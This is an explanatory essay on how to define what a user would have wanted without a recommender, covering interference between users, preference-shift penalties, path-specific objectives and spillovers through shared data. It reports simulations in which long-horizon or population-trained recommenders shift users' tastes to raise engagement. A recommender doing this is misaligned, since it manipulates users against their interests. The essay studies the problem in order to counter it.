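# How an AI system's effect on one user depends on everyone else who uses it: shared preferences, interference and no-agent baselines

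## What is a no-agent baseline, and what does it assume about other users?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as posts, videos or songs, each user sees. Users' preferences affect what they click on, and over months those preferences come to depend partly on what the system has shown them. A change over time in what a user wants or values, whatever its cause, is called a preference shift. Some AI researchers want to keep recommenders from steering users through such shifts. A natural starting point is to compare what a user wants now with the no-agent baseline, which is what the same user would have wanted if the AI system (the "agent") had not acted. This idea is clear enough for one user in isolation, but most users have friends on the same system, and "if the system had not acted" doesn't specify whether it still acted on those friends.

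### Why a recommender might change tastes

The social network X offers two feeds, one ranked by an algorithm and one in chronological order. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 field experiment that randomly assigned active US users to one feed or the other for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more with the platform, and their political opinions became more conservative. Switching the other way had little effect. A summary from Nature Asia (2026) adds that people on the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activist accounts. This may partly explain why turning the algorithm off had little effect, since people still follow those accounts afterward.

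The experiment shows that a feed can move opinions, but not that the feed gained anything by moving them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains how it could. Its model multiplies the user's liking for each feature of an item by the amount of that feature in the item, then adds up the products to get engagement. A pure techno track scores 2 with a listener whose liking for techno is 2. If the liking rises to 8, the same track scores 8, and the engagement reward doesn't account for the change in the listener.

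Some tastes also lead to more engagement than others. The catalogue may hold more material for them, or people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. A system that maximises only the next click can shift users toward these tastes unintentionally. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a reward. When that reward is engagement over a long period, training can favour a policy that gives up a few clicks now to make the user more engaged later.

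Carroll and colleagues simulated this with a cohort of users who had similar starting tastes, and made their choices less random, and so more predictable, in certain regions of taste. The long-horizon recommender pushed the cohort away from its starting tastes and into one of these regions. It collected an average engagement of 7.49 per user, against 5.71 for the short-sighted recommender. Measured by the users' starting tastes, though, its recommendations scored −0.08, against 1.99 for the short-sighted recommender's. The researchers say they deliberately chose a setting where manipulation increases engagement, so the results show that the incentive can work this way, but not how often it does on real platforms.

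### The user as they would have been

Comparing a user with their earlier self is a poor way to measure a recommender's effect, because people change anyway. They grow up, move house and make new friends, and a before-and-after comparison would count all of these changes as the recommender's effect.

A before-and-after measure can also miss an effect. Samsun Knight imagines a recommendation algorithm that controls all music discovery in 1978. It recommends some early hip-hop to listeners used to disco and funk. Engagement is low, since people need to hear an unfamiliar sound several times before they enjoy it, so the algorithm drops the genre and hip-hop never becomes popular. These listeners' tastes are the same before and after, so the measure would put the algorithm's effect on them at zero, even though they would have learned to love hip-hop without the algorithm.

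The baseline requires the same person, at the same moment, in a world without the system. Imbens and Rubin, in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, point out that this kind of comparison is familiar. Courts use it when they set damages by asking where the plaintiff would have stood without the harmful act. It also appears in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, when an angel shows George Bailey a world in which he was never born. In that world, his brother drowned as a child and the local pharmacist went to prison over a wrong prescription. The angel removes George from everybody's life at once. If the angel had removed him only from the pharmacist's life, the brother would have lived, and George would have seen a different town.

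There are other reasons to specify what "without the system" means. Imbens and Rubin give the example of a woman who got a good job because she went to college. The effect of college depends on whether she would otherwise have joined the army or an artists' colony. For a recommender, the alternative could be a chronological feed, as on X, random recommendations, or no app at all, and published methods use different ones. The starting date also matters, because someone who leaves the algorithmic feed today has already used it for years. The X result suggests that the effect of leaving is not simply the reverse of the effect of joining.

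A departure from the baseline isn't necessarily bad. Liang and Willemsen gave people a tool for exploring an unfamiliar music genre, and over six weeks the users' top tracks on Spotify moved somewhat closer to the genre they had picked. Most of them presumably wanted that. So Carroll and colleagues use their baseline as a conservative check, in which a large departure is a reason to look more closely and some of the flagged departures will turn out to be harmless.

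### Potential outcomes, and what the short notation hides

Statisticians have a notation for all this. Number the users, and write a_i = 1 if the system serves user i and a_i = 0 if it does not. Let Y_i(a_i) be the outcome for user i under each condition, say how much that user likes techno a year from now. Then Y_i(1) and Y_i(0) are the user's two potential outcomes, and the effect of the system on the user is

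Y_i(1) − Y_i(0).

For someone who uses the system, Y_i(0) is the no-agent baseline. Nobody can observe it, because each person experiences only one of the two conditions. It has to be estimated, usually from other people. The X experiment, for example, compared the average user in one group with the average user in the other.

Jerzy Neyman first wrote outcomes this way in 1923. As Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) remarks, the notation looks intuitive but has hidden assumptions. One of them is that Y_i(0) is a single number. If other people's access to the system affects user i, the outcome needs a longer form, Y_i(a_i, a_-i), where a_-i lists who else the system serves. The no-interference assumption is the claim that the second entry makes no difference:

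Y_i(a_i, a_-i) = Y_i(a_i, a′_-i) for any two lists a_-i and a′_-i.

We can write person i's potential outcome as Y_i(a_i), without listing everyone else's assignments, only if those assignments don't affect person i. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, calls the short form ill-defined when they do. With n people, there are 2^n ways to decide who gets the system, and in principle each person has a potential outcome for every one of them. For a group of twenty, that makes 1,048,576 potential outcomes per person, which assuming no interference reduces to two.

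The statistician David Cox defined "no interference" in *Planning of Experiments* (1958). VanderWeele, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Halloran (2014), in *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis*, cite his definition: the observation on one unit (a person, or a plot of land) does not depend on which treatments the other units get. To prevent interference, agricultural researchers left unfertilised "guard rows" between plots so that fertiliser on one would not reach the next. Rubin (1980), in *Comment on Randomization Analysis of Experimental Data*, combined no interference with a second condition, that each treatment comes in only one version, and called the pair the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA.

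*Extending the sufficient component cause model*, an epidemiology paper, connects the two conditions by treating a failure of either one as a treatment that comes in several unrecognised versions. On that reading, if a friend's use of the recommender matters to a user, "not served" covers two different treatments, one where the friend uses the recommender and one where the friend doesn't.

Data alone can't settle whether the assumption holds, so researchers also have to rely on outside knowledge of who can influence whom. Imbens and Rubin imagine testing the assumption by putting people in rooms in pairs, giving one person in each pair either aspirin or a placebo, and tracking the other person's headache. This would reveal interference within a room, but it assumes that the rooms don't affect one another.

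### Vaccines

Vaccination is the classic case where the assumption fails. If everyone else has had a perfect vaccine, vaccinating one more person achieves nothing, because there is nobody left to catch the disease from. The same injection can keep that person from getting sick when nobody else has been vaccinated.

The United Kingdom began routine vaccination of infants against meningococcal C disease in November 1999, and offered the vaccine to everyone under 18. About 75% of children and adolescents received it. VanderWeele and colleagues report that cases among the unvaccinated fell from 4.08 per 100,000 in 1998–99 to 1.36 in 2001–02, a drop of 67%. An unusually bad first year would inflate this before-and-after comparison, but lower transmission is the natural explanation. So a child's risk without the vaccine was about a third as high after the campaign as before it.

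The vaccine's benefit to the people who take it also changes. VanderWeele and colleagues reproduce an illustrative cholera trial, built on real data, that compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same communities. With 30% of a community vaccinated, the vaccinated had 3.64 fewer cases per 1,000 people per year than the unvaccinated. With 50% vaccinated, the difference was only 1.30. The gap shrank because the unvaccinated were safer when more of their neighbours were vaccinated, not because the vaccine had got worse. Someone who saw only the second figure would underrate the vaccine, partly because it was protecting the unvaccinated too.

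The overview *Causal Inference* (2025) names social networks alongside infectious disease as a setting where interference is common. Su and Yan (2026), writing from LinkedIn in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, say that violations of the no-interference assumption are ubiquitous in social networks and marketplaces. Suppose LinkedIn tests a new feed ranking on half its viewers. The people who write the posts get reactions from both halves and respond to the mixture, so no writer is cleanly in or out of the test.

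Causal inference is still possible despite this. The blog post *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026) reports Spiegelman's view that SUTVA is mostly unnecessary, and agrees that serious practical work now models spillovers directly. But anyone who defines a no-agent baseline without SUTVA, as Y_i(0, a_-i), has to specify a_-i.

### Ana and Ben

Take two friends, Ana and Ben, and one music recommender. The outcome is Ana's liking for techno, from 0 to 10. Ana hears music from the recommender if it serves her, and she also hears whatever Ben plays in the car, which depends on what the recommender has been giving Ben. Imbens and Rubin use a similar pair, two people with headaches in one room, where the one who skips the aspirin complains so much that the other's headache stays. Two people with two conditions each make four situations, so Ana has four potential outcomes. These numbers are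 invented:

| Ana's liking for techno | Ben served | Ben not served |
|---|---|---|
| Ana served | 8 | 5 |
| Ana not served | 6 | 2 |

In the actual world both friends use the recommender, and Ana is at 8. How much would she like techno without it?

If only Ana's account is closed, Ben still discovers techno and plays it in the car, and Ana ends up at 6. Compared with this baseline, the recommender is responsible for 2 of her 8 points. If neither of them has the recommender, Ben never starts playing techno, Ana hears almost none, and she stays at 2. Compared with this baseline, the recommender is responsible for 6 points. Both baselines correctly describe Ana without the recommender. Under the no-interference assumption, the two columns of the table would be identical, so there would be no need to choose between the baselines.

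An ordinary experiment doesn't remove the choice. Suppose researchers recruit a thousand strangers and switch the recommender off for half of them. The strangers don't play each other music, so there is no interference among the participants. Felton points out that the absence of interference among participants is only one version of the assumption. The participants' friends outside the study still have the recommender and still affect them. Even a flawless experiment of this kind would estimate only the left-hand column.

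That column is the useful one if Ana is deciding whether to close her account, because Ben will keep using the recommender whatever she does. But if we want to know what the recommender has done to Ana, it seems wrong to count the techno she picks up from Ben as part of her natural taste, since he got it from the recommender too. A safety method can use either column if Ben hardly influences Ana, because the values are then nearly the same. With the numbers in the table, though, a method that uses 6 as the baseline leaves out two thirds of the shift.

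## How do existing methods compute what a user would have wanted without the system?

Nobody can observe what Ana would want without the recommender, so a program has to estimate it. Carroll and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict how a user's tastes would have developed under a different recommender, then penalise the real recommender for departing from that path. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead uses the baseline to calculate the reward, so that a system gains nothing by changing what people want. Each method also makes an assumption about where tastes come from, which determines whether Ben can appear in Ana's baseline.

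### A model of how tastes move

Carroll and colleagues write a user's tastes at step t as a list of numbers, u_t. The tastes belong to a larger internal state, z, which also includes anything else that affects the user's later behaviour, such as what they expect the feed to contain. At each step the recommender offers a slate of items, s, the user picks one, and the state changes. The probability of each possible next state z′ is

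P(z′ | z, s).

In the formula, Ana's next state depends only on her present state and her own slate, not on anyone else's slate or tastes. If Ben plays techno in the car, the model can only treat the effect on Ana as random variation.

A platform records slates and clicks but never sees tastes. To get from clicks to tastes, the researchers assume they know how people choose:

P(user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β x·u_t).

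Here x·u_t is the engagement score from the techno example, and β sets how reliably the user picks the best match. If Ana keeps picking techno from slates that contain very little of it, this rule implies that she likes techno a lot. The researchers think some such assumption is almost unavoidable, because estimating both the tastes and the rule that connects them to clicks seems too difficult.

They then train a neural network on past interactions. The network takes a user's slates and choices so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next tastes. Combining this distribution with the choice rule and the next slate gives a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit what users picked. To predict choices well, the network has to learn implicitly how tastes change. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers draw a slate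 from it, draw a simulated choice, add both to the history and repeat. Averaging many runs gives the expected tastes at each future step.

The old recommender has already influenced today's users, so forecasting from their current tastes doesn't give a no-agent baseline. The researchers therefore train one network to estimate a user's tastes at first contact with the platform from what the user did later. A second network starts from this estimate and simulates how those tastes would have developed if a different recommender had been used from the beginning.

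No dataset contains the same person's path under two recommenders, so the researchers can't train this last network on real counterfactuals. They train it to reconstruct each user's actual history from their estimated starting tastes, then run it with different slates. This loses some information because the method estimates the user's starting tastes but not the rest of their starting state. The network did somewhat worse than the networks for forecasting and for working backwards when the researchers tested it on simulated users whose true counterfactual tastes they knew.

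### Natural preference shifts and the penalty

The simulated counterfactual still needs a recommender to supply the slates. Carroll and colleagues would like to know how preferences would develop in a person who could see all available content and had full control over how their own preferences changed, but nobody has data on such people. They approximate this with a recommender that picks items at random, and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

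A random recommender isn't designed to steer the user, but it still differs from having no recommender, because the user is still on the app and a random sample from a mostly pop catalogue will be mostly pop. The researchers also use a cruder baseline, the user's initial tastes.

To measure the departure, let x_t be the item the user picks at step t under the real recommender, and let v_t be the user's baseline tastes at that step. The distance is

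D = Σ_t E[x_t·u_t − x_t·v_t],

where E means the expected value. In words, score each chosen item by the tastes the user has now, score it again by the baseline tastes, and add up the differences. If Ana's liking for techno is 8 and her baseline liking is 6, every pure techno track she picks adds 2 to the distance. With a baseline of 2, it would add 6.

D depends on whether the baseline Ana would have enjoyed the things that the real Ana chose. Despite its name, it doesn't directly measure how far apart two sets of tastes are. If Ana has also gone off jazz but neither set of slates leads her to pick any, that change adds nothing to D.

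The penalised objective is engagement minus ν₁ times the distance from the initial tastes, u_0, and minus ν₂ times the distance from the natural tastes, n_t. Since each distance contains the engagement score, the terms combine into

Σ_t E[(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) x_t·u_t + ν₁ x_t·u_0 + ν₂ x_t·n_t].

So the penalty is equivalent to a bonus for items the user would have liked anyway. In the experiments, all three scores have equal weight, so ν₁ and ν₂ are both one third.

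### What the penalty did in simulation

Checking the method requires knowing people's true tastes, so Carroll and colleagues tested it on the simulated cohort described earlier. Tastes and items are directions on a circle, and users engage more with items closer to their tastes. The cohort starts with tastes around 130°. The simulated users, which follow a model adapted from economics, expect future feeds to look like the current one and drift towards tastes that those feeds would satisfy. Their choices are most predictable when their tastes are near 80° or 270°, and much more predictable near 270° than near 80°. Under random slates, most of them drift towards 80°, but the unpenalised long-horizon recommender pushes them to 270°.

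The data consisted of 10,000 interaction histories, each 10 steps long. The network trained on 7,500 of them and estimated tastes almost as accurately as a calculation that had access to the true dynamics. The table gives cumulative scores per simulated user for recommenders trained and scored with the true dynamics (rounding makes the sums slightly inexact).

| Chosen items scored by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
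|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, and raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. The rise is unsurprising, because training maximised that sum. More impressively, the method still worked when the researchers trained the recommender entirely on the learned model, as a real platform might have to. That version scored 15.52 on the true users.

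The learned model was less accurate at estimating how bad a recommender was. The unpenalised recommender's true score under natural tastes was −1.09, but the model estimated it at 2.05. The model still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so a platform could use it to compare two candidates. But a platform that investigated only recommenders with negative estimated scores would have missed the unpenalised one.

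The training data also suited the method. About half of the histories came from a recommender that showed random slates 80% of the time, so the data included plenty of behaviour close to the baseline the network had to estimate. A commercial platform may have very little data of this kind. Its histories would also come from people whose friends were using the platform, so the network could learn the friends' influence as part of how tastes change naturally.

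### Removing the reason to change tastes

To use a penalty, someone has to decide how large it should be for a given change in taste. Farquhar and colleagues want to avoid this. They accept that a system will have side effects on its users, and try to ensure that it has no incentive to seek them.

Their method first divides the world into two parts. The delicate state is the part that is hard to write a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example, because there may be no defensible ranking of beliefs that a designer could reward, and a system that tried to change them could do a lot of damage. Everything else is the robust state, which the system may influence on purpose.

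In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking the path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The method instead scores each plan as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did. The short way then counts as blocked even after a push, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way.

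If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent starts its next calculation from the new situation and takes the short way. It also has no incentive to pull the person out. The agent can adapt to changes in the delicate state but can't gain by causing them.

For the general case, Farquhar and colleagues draw the agent's situation as a graph whose arrows show what influences what. The agent can have an incentive to control users' tastes only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through the tastes to its reward. A path-specific objective cuts the arrows into the tastes and counts only the effects that travel by other routes. The researchers prove that, up to a constant, this amounts to scoring an action a by

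U(a, Z_ā),

where U is the total reward and Z_ā is the delicate state as it would have been if the agent had taken a default action ā. For a music recommender, this means counting the clicks that the same recommendations would have received from Ana with her baseline tastes.

The score resembles the natural-tastes term in Carroll and colleagues' penalised objective. They add that term to ordinary engagement, whereas a path-specific objective replaces ordinary engagement. A recommender trained with Carroll's penalty can therefore still increase its total reward by making a user's current tastes easier to satisfy, as long as the gain in engagement outweighs the loss on the other two terms.

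### Three baselines and one rule

The formula leaves open how to find Z_ā. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

| Baseline | Tastes used in the score | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Tastes simulated under a trusted alternative, such as random recommendations | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | Tastes moved forward by a rule for how they usually change | Knowledge of how tastes change by themselves |
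| Fixed state | Tastes as they were at the start | A record of those tastes, and little natural change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and regard the other two as heuristics. Natural preference shifts are a policy baseline that uses a random recommender as the trusted alternative, and initial tastes are a fixed-state baseline.

The value used for the user's tastes must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated. Suppose a designer re-estimates Ana's "natural" tastes every month from her latest clicks. The recommender can then raise its future scores by changing what she clicks on now, because next month's baseline will include the change. This restores the influence that cutting the arrow was meant to remove. A baseline estimated from other people has the same problem if the recommender's actions towards Ana also influence those people.

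Path-specific effects are also hard to measure, because they describe a mixed world in which the recommendations took place but the user's tastes developed as if they hadn't. Farquhar and colleagues point out that no experiment can identify such an effect beyond a single time step without further assumptions. A designer can compute the effect directly in a simulation, but for real people the accuracy of the estimate depends on how good the causal model is.

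### Ten types of user and ten types of article

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a news simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A 10-by-10 matrix, W, gives each user type's interest in each article type. Each user type also has a loyalty score that determines how often its members visit. At each visit, the recommender picks an article and the user may click on it.

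In the appendix of Krueger and colleagues, showing article type y to user type x has two effects:

- x's interest in y goes up by 0.003, after which the simulation rescales x's interests to keep their overall size constant;
- x's loyalty changes in proportion to x's interest in y.

Farquhar and colleagues keep this set-up with small changes, such as raising loyalty only when the user clicks. They treat the whole matrix W as the delicate state. They include loyalty in the robust state because they see nothing wrong with winning loyal users through good service.

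The delicate state thus contains the interests of all ten types, but the simulation includes no social influence between types. Showing an article to type 3 changes only type 3's interests, and no equation connects what type 3 likes to what type 4 likes. The types affect each other only through the recommender's traffic and training. If type 3 becomes more loyal, it accounts for more of the visits and type 4 for fewer. All types also share one recommender, so what it learns from type 3 can alter what it shows to type 4.

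All visitors of a type share one row of interests, so showing an article to one visitor changes what the next visitor of that type wants. The simplest interpretation is that each type is a single representative person, because the simulation doesn't model friendships or partial influence.

The recommenders learn by population-based training, which trains many systems side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Krueger and colleagues had found that this selection step made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Each system learned only to predict the current click, but selection favored systems whose users had become easier to predict. Farquhar and colleagues changed the selection score to depend on users' baseline interests instead of the interests the system had produced.

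Over 100 runs, all three baselines reduced the drift compared with ordinary selection. The policy baseline, which used random recommendations as the alternative, did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. The random alternative replaces the recommender for all ten types at once, but this choice matters little because the types don't directly influence each other.

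The drift didn't stop, though, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, whether or not the recommender has an incentive to change them. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. An accurate one causes more, because it shows people the same topics again and again.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only when the delicate state is also stable, meaning that undirected behaviour is unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being knocked about. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions, but say that proving stability is an open problem.

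This result also matters for natural preference shifts, because if random recommendations change tastes, a baseline with a random recommender already includes some of the influence it is supposed to exclude.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues tried training several recommenders in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moving each recommender to another copy at every step. If a recommender gives up clicks now to make its users more predictable later, a different recommender is serving those users by the time the benefit arrives. This remedy doesn't estimate anyone's baseline tastes.

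Swapping worked in simple tests. In one, an agent plays each round of a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, and should take the immediate reward without investing in later rounds. Population-based training often led agents to invest anyway, and swapping reduced this to near the level seen without such training. The technique assumes that "different copies of the environment do not influence each other". If the copies were groups of real users, this would mean assuming no interference between groups, and friendships across groups would violate that assumption.

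In the news simulation, swapping failed even though the copies were fully separate. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies diverge, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test, swapping at first slowed learning, which also slowed the drift in users' interests. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests drifted further in the end.

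### Successors since 2024

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, brought these methods into one framework. They describe a person's way of evaluating outcomes by a variable θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action a changes both the outside world s and the person:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The baseline is the "natural reward evolution", the distribution of paths θ takes if the AI always does nothing. By this definition, an AI influences a person if it produces any other distribution.

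In this framework they compare eight objectives. One of them evaluates the AI's actions at each step by the preferences the person would have had at that step under inaction:

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | inaction) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1),

where R_θ is the reward as judged by someone in state θ. They list both 2022 methods as implicitly similar to this objective.

An AI that judges outcomes by a user's natural preferences can still change what the user prefers. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but left alone he'll never pursue it, and if he did become one, he would hate it. His natural preferences favour the poet's life, so an AI that maximises them pushes him into it, and he ends up with preferences he would never have had otherwise. Similarly, a recommender might turn a listener who has always wanted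 to love opera into an exhausted opera-goer.

A designer could instead require that the person's preferences follow exactly the same distribution as under inaction. This rules out influence by definition, but in most of the paper's examples it leaves inaction as the only optimal policy. Another objective, ParetoUD, allows influence if every possible version of the person judges the policy at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that meet this condition, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. This also often leaves inaction as the only optimal policy. For example, Bob wants never to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them constantly if he became a believer, so no policy that shows him any can satisfy both versions of him. The researchers conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to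 be practical.

They also acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. In their examples the AI deals with one person, so it doesn't matter whether doing nothing means withdrawing from that person or from everyone. They suggest that θ could stand for the combined preferences of a group, but leave this for later work.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real cases. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so the aim should be to govern it. Their proposal maximises a person's estimated well-being while limiting, among other constraints, how far the system may move preferences relative to a reference policy. It therefore still uses a baseline, but allows some departure from it. They discuss at length how imitation and social networks shape what people want, but their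 equations model only one person's preferences and beliefs and the surrounding world.

Opinion dynamics, a much older line of research, studies how people's views change as they interact, so its equations include other people from the start. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes between learning a model of changing preferences from data, as Carroll and colleagues did in 2022, and adapting an existing one. Many of the existing models come from opinion dynamics.

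Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, take the second route. They describe Kanwal and Tran's approach as a problem about a pair, one user and one AI, and extend it to a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. At each step, user i's values V_i change by

w(N_i − V_i) + α(M_i − V_i) + other terms.

N_i is the average of the values held by i's neighbours in a social network, and M_i is the assistant's estimate of i's values, which lags behind the real ones. The weights w and α set how strongly the neighbours and the assistant, respectively, influence i's values. The other terms represent random exploration and learning from the wider environment.

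Tomašev and colleagues built this model by hand to study whether assistants could lock a society into outdated values, and they don't use it to compute anyone's no-agent baseline. But the model contains the term that the 2022 methods lack. If Ana alone gives up her assistant, her α becomes zero, but Ben's assistant still pulls Ben's values, and part of that pull reaches Ana through w.

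## How does the system's effect on one user reach other users?

In Tomašev and colleagues' equation, other users affect Ana's values only through her neighbours in a social network. Real platforms also connect people who have never met. Ana can see how many strangers have downloaded a song, get recommendations that a program learned from strangers' clicks, and hear music that somebody made because a feed rewards that kind of music. The people around her may also have changed their idea of what music is ordinary.

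Some of these influences continue after Ana closes her account, and only those can change her baseline. The rest change what the recommender does to her while she uses it, so in the table of her potential outcomes they would alter only the row where the recommender serves her.

### People and popularity signals

Ben playing techno in the car is the simplest case because Ana knows Ben and hears the music directly. Online, a friend's influence can be as slight as a name next to an article. In *Algorithms vs. Peers*, Huang, Ji and Lin (2025) measured the effect of showing these names on WeChat, a Chinese social media platform with a channel for articles that a user's contacts have endorsed. For two weeks, about 714,000 users saw who had endorsed each article, and a similar number got endorsed articles without the names. With the names visible, the articles that people clicked on were 0.68% more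 likely to be on a topic they hadn't clicked on in the previous month. This is a small effect on clicks, and the study didn't test whether anybody's interests changed.

Strangers can influence each other too. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website called Music Lab that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Its 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download the songs.

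The site randomly assigned each new arrival to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social influence condition, they also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group among eight "worlds". Every song started with zero downloads in each world, and participants saw only their own world's counts, so the researchers could watch the same music market develop eight times.

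They measured a song's success by its market share, its fraction of all downloads in a world. Market shares were more unequal in all eight social worlds than in the independent condition, with popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular.

The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds, taken over all pairs of worlds and all songs. Some difference would arise by chance even if nobody influenced anybody, so they estimated that amount by repeatedly splitting the independent group in half at random and comparing the halves. The social worlds differed from one another by more than these halves did. The researchers also used a song's downloads in the independent group as a measure of its quality. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

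The first time Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment, the site displayed the songs in a grid, in random order. The second time, people in the social worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. The researchers attribute this to a stronger social signal. Position may also explain some of the increase, because people tend to try whatever is at the top of a list, and a recommender controls position too.

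Music Lab had no personalised recommender, yet two people with the same tastes could encounter different hits because earlier participants had happened to choose different songs. Ana's baseline, meaning what she would have listened to without a recommender, therefore depends partly on luck and may be best described as a range of outcomes with probabilities attached.

A platform could also influence the early choices on purpose. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the songs' apparent popularity, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but not for the market as a whole.

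Both experiments measured what people downloaded in a single visit, not whether their tastes changed permanently. The participants couldn't talk to each other. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where marketing, critics and the media also affect what people choose.

Comments carry more information than a download count. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, tested the effect of comments on Facebook with Color of Change, a US racial justice organisation. They first advertised the organisation's posts to about 135,000 users and collected the comments. Then they showed some of the same posts to roughly a million new users, with either no comments or two. The two comments were both supportive, both opposing, or one of each.

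Compared with no comments, the opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and clicks to the organisation's website by 15%. Supportive comments had little effect on either. In a separate survey experiment, two opposing comments from strangers made people's attitudes less progressive and reduced their donations to the organisation by 7.2%.

The feed affects which comments appear under a post. In the first phase, people in conservative areas commented on the posts more often than people in progressive areas, and their comments were overwhelmingly negative. If a recommender shows a post to such readers early on, later readers will probably find more opposing comments under it. A recommender that favours posts with many reactions may then spread the post further. Donati and Song hid all new comments during the main experiment to stop participants from influencing each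 other, so their figures cover only one step of this process.

### Shared learning

Influence can also pass from one user to another through the recommender's training data, even if neither sees what the other did. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which users' choices become training data and the trained system influences their next choices, which become training data again. Most platforms don't run a separate loop for each user, so a recommender trained on data from thousands of people who moved from disco to techno will start offering techno to other disco listeners.

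This complicates A/B tests, which randomly give users one of two versions of a product. Suppose a platform tests a new recommendation algorithm on some users while the rest keep the old one. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, explain that both algorithms usually train on the combined clicks of both groups. The new algorithm can then change what the old one recommends, even though the old one's code stays the same.

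*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) analyses a field experiment in which a large platform boosted recently published content in some countries and not in others. People in the untreated countries also began to consume more of this content. The increase was larger in countries whose users engaged with much the same content as the treated users. The likely explanation is that the treated users' clicks showed which new items were appealing, and the old algorithm in the untreated countries also used this information.

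The platform assigned whole countries, so friendships are a less likely explanation. They are still possible, because countries with similar tastes often share a language, and people in those countries may have friends and follow media across the border.

The same paper gives a simple model. Write a_i = 1 if user i has the new algorithm and a_i = 0 if user i has the old one. Leaving out a term for the size of the catalogue, user i's outcome is

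Y_i = β(a_i) + Σ_j w_ij γ(a_i, a_j).

Here β is the effect of the user's own algorithm, and γ is the benefit that this algorithm gets from the data of a user on algorithm a_j. The weight w_ij measures how relevant user j's data is to user i. These weights connect people with similar tastes, not neighbours in a social network, so Ana may have a large weight with a stranger and a small one with her sister.

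Suppose data from the new algorithm is worth γ_1 to either algorithm, and data from the old one is worth γ_0. In a test that gives each algorithm half the users, both groups learn from the same mixture, so the benefit of better data cancels out when researchers compare them. Switching everyone from the old algorithm to the new one would change user i's outcome by an additional

(γ_1 − γ_0) Σ_j w_ij,

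and the test misses all of it.

The test can even favour the wrong algorithm. Li and colleagues prove this for multi-armed bandits, a standard model in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. They measure an algorithm by its regret, the payoff it loses compared with always choosing the best option. A "greedy" algorithm always picks whatever has done best so far. If the best song happens to do badly with its first few listeners, the greedy algorithm may never play it again, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

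When the greedy algorithm shares data with one that sometimes tries other options, the exploring algorithm bears the losses from experimenting, and the greedy one learns from the results. The greedy algorithm's expected regret then stays below a fixed constant, while a good exploring algorithm's regret grows in proportion to log T. An A/B test would rank the greedy algorithm first, although it does much worse on its own. This error doesn't occur when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much. The payoffs in this model never change, so the result concerns what people see, not how their tastes develop.

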